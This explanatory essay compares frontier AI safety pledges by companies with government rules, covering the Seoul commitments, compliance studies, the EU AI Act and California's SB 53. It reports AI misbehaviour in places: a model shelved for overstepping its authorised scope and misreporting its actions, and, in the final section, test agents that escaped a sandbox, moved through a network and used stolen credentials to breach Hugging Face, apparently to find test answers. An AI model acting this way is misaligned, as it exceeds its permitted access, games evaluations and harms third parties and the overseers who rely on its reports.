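# Should Frontier AI Safety Commitments Come from Governments or from the Companies Themselves?

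## What companies and governments have each promised

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises about how to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm. Companies and governments have both made them since 2023, often at the same international summits. The best-known company promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), which sixteen developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

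"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. The Seoul signatories defined it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Because this definition is relative, the frontier models of 2024 have long since dropped out of the category, and the promises now apply to the models that replaced them.

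The risks at issue are narrower than general worries about AI such as biased decisions or lost jobs. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described two of them in a joint statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model might give terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by circumventing its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Six months earlier, governments had also singled out cybersecurity in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They added that these risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands the capabilities behind them. Rule-makers therefore have to write rules for frontier AI before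 they know what the next model can do.

Four kinds of document deal with these risks, and they differ in legal force. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise by a company that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own. A declaration is a joint political statement by governments that creates no legal duty for states or companies. A code sets out detailed practices for companies to adopt, and its legal force depends on any law it is tied to. Developers who sign the EU Code of Practice of 2025, for example, use it to show that they meet duties they already have under the EU AI Act. A law, such as that Act or California's SB 53, binds companies whether or not they agree.

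### The declarations of Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies on them, while accepting that those policies "may differ based on national circumstances". They said that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. The Declaration contains no deadline and no test that a model has to pass.

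The second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, produced two government texts. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed the creation of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test models and study their risks) and more cooperation among them. They only "note" the companies' pledges, in half a sentence. The next day's Ministerial Statement is more specific. Ministers recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks for managing frontier risks. They also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.

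The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The signed wording is weaker, recording a plan to collaborate and a hope of having proposals to discuss. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts oblige any company to do anything.

### The text of the Seoul commitments

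The companies' document is much more concrete. Its first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. In February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

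Each of the original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by that summit. A safety framework is a document explaining how a company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do at set levels of risk. Twelve of the twenty companies had a published policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes", describe what the companies should do and what their frameworks should explain.

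Five of the eight paragraphs cover the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Companies promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They are to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, including security to prevent theft of unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). Finally, they promise to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

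The procedure contains the document's strongest promise. A company will continue to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk below that threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The second outcome is internal accountability. Each company promises to assign roles, responsibilities and resources for keeping the first five promises. The third is transparency. Companies promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should share further detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again "as appropriate". They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders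 take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

### Where the thresholds lie

Under these commitments, a company can set its own risk limit, design the tests, judge its safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a model that would enable a person with no scientific training to make a biological weapon. Tests before release suggest that a new model comes close. The developer adds filters, trains the model to refuse such requests, and tests again. If it then judges that the remaining risk is below the limit, it may release the model without breaking its commitment.

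The commitments let each company define its own thresholds, which may be based on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. They contain no number, no list of forbidden capabilities and no minimum standard for a threshold. The law firm Freshfields also read the text as covering risks that each company itself deems intolerable. Two signatories could set very different limits on the same danger and both comply fully.

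The commitments place some constraints on the thresholds. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one, which rules out the vaguest definitions. Trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", should have a say in defining them. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements, although ministers at Seoul had only expressed hope for proposals on thresholds of their own. A company may revise its approach as the science develops if it explains its reasons publicly. This is sensible in a young field, but it also lets a company move an inconvenient threshold without breaking its commitments.

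Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the two sets of Seoul documents as dividing the work between companies and countries. Companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the levels at which risks become severe. Only the companies firmly committed to doing their part by a set date.

### The part governments played

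Governments helped bring about the companies' voluntary pledges. Ministers told the UK Parliament that, before the Bletchley summit, the government had worked with leading developers and encouraged them to publish their safety policies. METR dates the first such policies to September 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* credits the British and South Korean governments with having "secured" the commitments of May 2024. The two governments announced those commitments, and the UK government maintains the list of signatories on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a later example of government involvement in such pledges.

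A government that hosts such a pledge supplies an audience, a deadline and some pressure, but gains no power to inspect or penalise. In Seoul, the host governments did not set the limits either. The result falls somewhere between self-regulation and an agreement with governments.

### From safety to innovation

Later summits shifted their focus away from severe risk. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* recounts that Paris in 2025 widened the agenda to public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure, and that by New Delhi in February 2026 the main theme was the spread of AI and its use for development. In India, companies made new voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that these cover understanding how people use AI in practice and testing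 models in more languages and contexts. These aims are useful but have little bearing on when to withhold a dangerous model. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, backed the governments' declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. The companies' 2024 text remains the most detailed safety promise from the summits.

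### The case for company commitments

The first argument for commitments from companies is that developers know more about their models than outside officials do. Developers have a model before anyone else, know how they trained it, can test versions that the public will never see, and employ many of the people who know how to run such tests. An official drafting a rule from outside may choose the wrong measurement, or one that the next generation of models makes meaningless.

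Company commitments also have the advantage of speed, since a company can rewrite its framework in weeks when a new capability appears, while a statute may take years to pass or amend. The Seoul signatories cited the "evolving state of the science" as their reason for leaving room to change their approaches.

Pledges also cross borders more easily than laws do. China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, had signed the company commitments the day before, and MiniMax and 01.ai signed later. No legislature has authority over all twenty companies, which also include firms from the United States, Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

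These advantages are real, but each has a limit. A company's expertise qualifies it to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but gives it no special standing to decide what likelihood the rest of the world should accept. A company that can revise its rules quickly can loosen them as easily as tighten them. The Seoul commitments probably attracted a broad list of signatories more easily because the text let each one choose its own thresholds.

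### The case for government commitments

The case for governments rests largely on competition. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a RAND study of public attitudes, reason that competition pushes firms to put speed, capability and market share ahead of caution. A developer that holds back a model for safety bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival with a laxer threshold or none. A law that imposes the same limit on both would remove this disadvantage, so even a company that sincerely wants to be cautious has reason to want one.

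Governments can also punish companies that break the rules. Sargent and colleagues review several proposals, including licensing systems in which only organisations that meet strict safety and security requirements may operate the most capable models. A regulator could fine an operator or withdraw its licence. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge faces embarrassment and any further consequences that others choose to impose.

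Another question is who has the right to decide, since a pathogen made with a model's help would harm people who never used the product or agreed to the risk. Voters can remove a government that sets the limit badly, but they can't remove a company's board.

The weak point of this case is the limited reach of national law. Sargent and colleagues note that developers can move their work to less restrictive countries, and that countries may relax their safeguards to attract investment. Countries would then be in the same kind of race that national law was meant to stop between firms, so some proposals call for international licensing and inspection. Other proposals divide the work within one country, giving government the authority and relying on industry for technical knowledge. In co-regulation, for example, the law sets the duty and companies help write the detailed rules.

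### What the public prefers

In an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, 62% preferred government-led AI safety standards, 24% preferred company-led standards and 14% were not sure, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Before choosing, respondents read that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies "understand the technology best" and should lead on safety standards, while others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents preferred government-led standards.

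The institute is a policy group with an interest in the subject. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the survey sample came from opt-in web panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The wording of the question matters more, because under the company-led option firms would both write the standards and judge whether they were meeting them. The survey had no option for people who would accept companies writing the rules as long as an outsider checked compliance.

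In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 61% of voters chose some part of government to oversee AI, almost exactly the AI Policy Institute's figure. The poll surveyed 1,001 registered voters, chosen at random from a national voter file. The technology industry was the most common single answer, at 28%, because the vote for government was split among state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported these results as showing little agreement.

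Public support for company rules also depends on whether companies write them together or separately. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey of US adults in which 54% said that the government should create rules for AI developers and 53% said that companies should work together on a shared set, so many people evidently favoured both. Only 16% thought that each company should be allowed to make its own rules, as the Seoul commitments allow for thresholds. Many people would rather trust neither side. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% named independent experts from outside both government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

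## Whether companies have kept their pledges

A company can publish the safety framework it promised, but the framework may be poor, or the company may set it aside when following it would delay a product. Outsiders can easily check whether the framework exists. Judging its quality is harder, and finding out whether the company followed it under pressure is harder still, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

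### Publishing what they promised

The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the promise in full. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Some of the ten had published something. Meta, for example, released a framework shortly before the deadline, but the group judged that it fell short of the company's promise.

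METR's December 2025 count of twelve frameworks is still the latest. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight signatories as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

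The Seoul deadline probably still had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025.

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks each one against material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

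The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results, and the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This is especially likely for security, where describing defences in detail could help attackers. The average score for watermarking and labelling AI-generated content was high, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to publish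 what they did to meet each one.

### The quality of the frameworks

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

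The youth of the field explains only part of this. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep developing without breaking its word, and outsiders have no clear standard to hold it to.

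The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its July 2026 index. The 37 indicators covered safety frameworks and broader matters such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, the best grade was a B- and two companies received an F.

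These ratings depend heavily on what the raters chose to measure. Anthropic scored 80% on its White House commitments, 34% in SaferAI's rating and a C+ from the institute's panel. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. They scored whether a framework contains a practice, without judging how well it would work, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20% because it also counted research and conduct. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

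The institute's grades depend even more on opinion, since each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several panel members are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, including all three that failed. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their model weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

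Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places in all three assessments, although the methods and scores differed. None of the raters considered even these two companies' frameworks strong.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation of a broken Seoul commitment concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, without a safety report. Google called the release "experimental" but within days opened the model to all its free users. It published a short model card (a document describing how a developer built and tested a model) 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results, showing "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME.

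That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a "troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had rigorously checked the model. In April, a Google product head had said that the company had already run safety tests and would publish the results at the full launch, after using an experimental release to collect feedback.

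The wording of the Seoul commitments gives Google only a weak defence on timing. The signatories promised to report publicly but set no date, and they did not define deployment. Even PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. But a model open to hundreds of millions of people is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word.

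The complaint about outside testing is stronger. Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks. Google's April update mentioned external testers without naming them, and the company did not answer when a reporter asked whether any government had tested the model. In August it told TIME that the UK institute had received the model only after the release, so British government testers could not influence the decision to release it. The commitments did not require Google to give them that chance, but Google took five months to provide the explanation it had promised.

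Other companies have similar records. TIME reported that OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release. OpenAI also declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of that framework had contained specific thresholds for cyber capabilities, which Grok 4 exceeded. Stelling and colleagues point out that the final version, published in August, no longer contained them.

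### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy linked levels of capability to required safeguards and implied that the company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. The company says it applied the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

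In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause, giving several reasons (Anthropic 2026). Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

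The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the safeguards already in place, but moves protection of model weights against theft by states from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. In return, Anthropic promises a public roadmap of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

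Whether this broke a promise depends partly on a footnote in the old policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund thought the company probably would not have paused anyway, and they prefer an honest revision to a commitment that nobody would follow. They also worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they point out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

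Anthropic's new policy is also in some tension with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risk stays above the company's threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic can report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still release its own model. Anthropic may argue that its model adds little to that risk, but outsiders would have to rely largely on the company's own assessment.

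Other companies retreated too. In December 2025 METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development and nine included conditions for halting deployment. By the following summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July, and the policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

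### How competition strains a promise

A developer that holds back an unsafe model risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The delay also protects the public less if the rival releases a similar model, because people then face much the same danger. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

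A company can make its promise depend on what its rivals do, which protects it from being the only one to hold back. But if two companies each reserve the right to drop a safeguard once the other has done so, then when one drops it, the other can too. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

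Strict thresholds can also distort a company's judgment of its own models. If crossing one would trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has an incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as another justification for its revision.

Competition can also encourage companies to adopt safety measures when those measures are affordable. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later added comparable filters against biological weapons. Competitive pressure doesn't excuse every retreat from a pledge. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have bound itself to less demanding steps, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a set capability.

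### GPT-6.1 Astra and the outside evaluators

The clearest example of restraint came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had expected to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One concerned staying within its authorised scope, and the other how it reported its actions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

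This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety without a law forcing it to. It is weaker evidence that a company would give up a model that was dangerous but otherwise excellent. An AI agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had business reasons to hold it back. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the standard itself and made its own judgment that the model had not met it.

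Outsiders gained a better view of such decisions that autumn. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

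Evaluators with this kind of access may be able to compare what a framework requires with what staff did, which nobody can do from published documents alone. But they depend on the company's consent. That may be changing in the United States. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

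### What former employees add

Some broken promises come to light only because people inside a company talk about them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than humans. The following May, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received it, citing several people familiar with the team's work. No public document would have shown this. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

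Former employees are imperfect witnesses because they may have grievances, they saw only part of the company, and their knowledge goes out of date. Their accounts are most credible when several people independently describe the same specific event, as they did in this case.

Companies can also discourage employees from speaking. Until the press reported the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their vested shares at stake. A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta in 2026 for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations,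 which helps only if someone with authority acts on the reports.

### Two older industry bodies

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. The US chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to follow common codes on safety and pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. The paper concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what the programme requires.

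US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and rate every plant, and the heads of the other operators learn the results. They have good reason to care, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO is also backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down.

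In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and senior executives left. Peer inspections had identified the problem, but the company changed course only after the regulator ordered the shutdown.

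The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical guidance on safety frameworks and helps members share information about risks. The six companies that belonged to it at the end of 2024 averaged 74% in the study of the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This does not show that the Forum improved their conduct, because they were also among the largest developers and the first to sign.

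The Forum resembles Responsible Care much more than INPO. It does not inspect its members or rate them against a common standard, and it is not backed by a regulator that can act on its findings. In one respect it requires less than Responsible Care did, because the chemical companies accepted shared codes, while each Forum member writes its own framework.

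## What happens when a commitment is broken

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model with strong hacking skills until it has installed certain safeguards. Its testers find that a new model has those skills, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The consequences depend on whether the promise rests only on a pledge, such as the Seoul commitments, or also on a law, such as the EU AI Act or California's SB 53.

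### Under the Seoul commitments

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House Accord has an enforcer. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Legal scholars have therefore looked for existing laws that could apply indirectly to a broken pledge. The most obvious is the law against deception. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company told customers that it had followed its framework when it had not, the FTC could investigate and order it to stop making the claim.

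An FTC deception case would be hard to win on the Seoul text alone, because phrases like "as appropriate" leave little that could be proved false. A company that sincerely made a promise and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking a later order. It would also have to choose to bring a case, and Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

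Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company that falsely tells investors it follows its framework may have to compensate those who lose money when the truth comes out. Those investors must show that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts often dismiss claims over vague or hopeful statements. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim they were misled. Victims of a dangerous model who own no shares cannot use this route at all.

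Those victims could sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. A pledge can matter even to a company that never signed it. If most leading developers test for biological risks before release, a court may treat that practice as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. But common practice doesn't settle what counts as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, an appeals court faulted the owners of two tugboats for not having working radios aboard, although most of the industry did without them.

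The main obstacle to a negligence claim is proving that the missing safeguard caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal used the model as one tool among several. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. And victims can usually sue only after they have been harmed, which is a serious weakness when the harm might be a pandemic.

### Under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the company has legal duties whether or not it has made any promise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, explains that these duties grow with the computing power used in training. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks,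 report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's AI Office can apply these heavier duties to a model below that threshold if it judges the risk high enough.

The Act states the duties broadly and leaves the detail to the EU Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. Outside testing was among the most disputed points. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, said that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts.

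Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. They can rely on the Code to show compliance and can expect more trust from the Commission, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that does not sign has the same duties but must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

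Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back frontier model development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. xAI therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

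If the company in the example had signed the Code, ignoring its framework would not be an offence in itself. But it could no longer rely on the Code to show that it had reduced the model's risks, as the Act requires. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand the company's documents, appoint experts to evaluate the model, and ask for access to the source code. It can require the company to add safeguards or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

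If a company offers to take specific steps against a serious risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making that offer legally binding. Christoph compares this to the way the EU settles competition cases.

### Under California and New York law

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers fewer companies. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three such models in May 2026, and about fifteen others above the EU's threshold for heavier duties. Companies often don't disclose training compute, so both counts may be too low.

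A covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The release in the example would therefore break the law, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

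An employee who knew about the missing safeguards might be the only person able to expose the breach. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff who report serious dangers and lets those staff sue. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), they can win a court order and their legal fees, but no damages. These remedies may not reassure someone who expects to lose valuable shares.

Later amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, much more like SB 53. It now applies to developers of the same size and requires them to publish and follow their own frameworks. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. But legislators removed the act's whistleblower protections and outside audit requirement.

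California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than either law. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would also have restricted the use of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee them. Under SB 1047, a company could have followed its own framework perfectly and still broken the law. Illinois has since included mandatory outside evaluation in its own bill, SB 315.

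### The maximum fines compared

If the developer in the example had a yearly turnover of $40 billion, the maximum EU fine would be 3% of that, or $1.2 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.0025% of turnover. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to reach the EU maximum.

Both numbers are maximums, and a first fine in either place might be far lower. A company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model a month early has little financial reason to fear a $1 million penalty. Bad publicity or a court order to change its practices might worry it more.

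### The breach of Hugging Face

The first major test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and had confined them to an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test.

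About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself. OpenAI says it learned its agents were responsible only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The law mostly limits the reporting duty to incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

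The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them and to let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. OpenAI set the terms and let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

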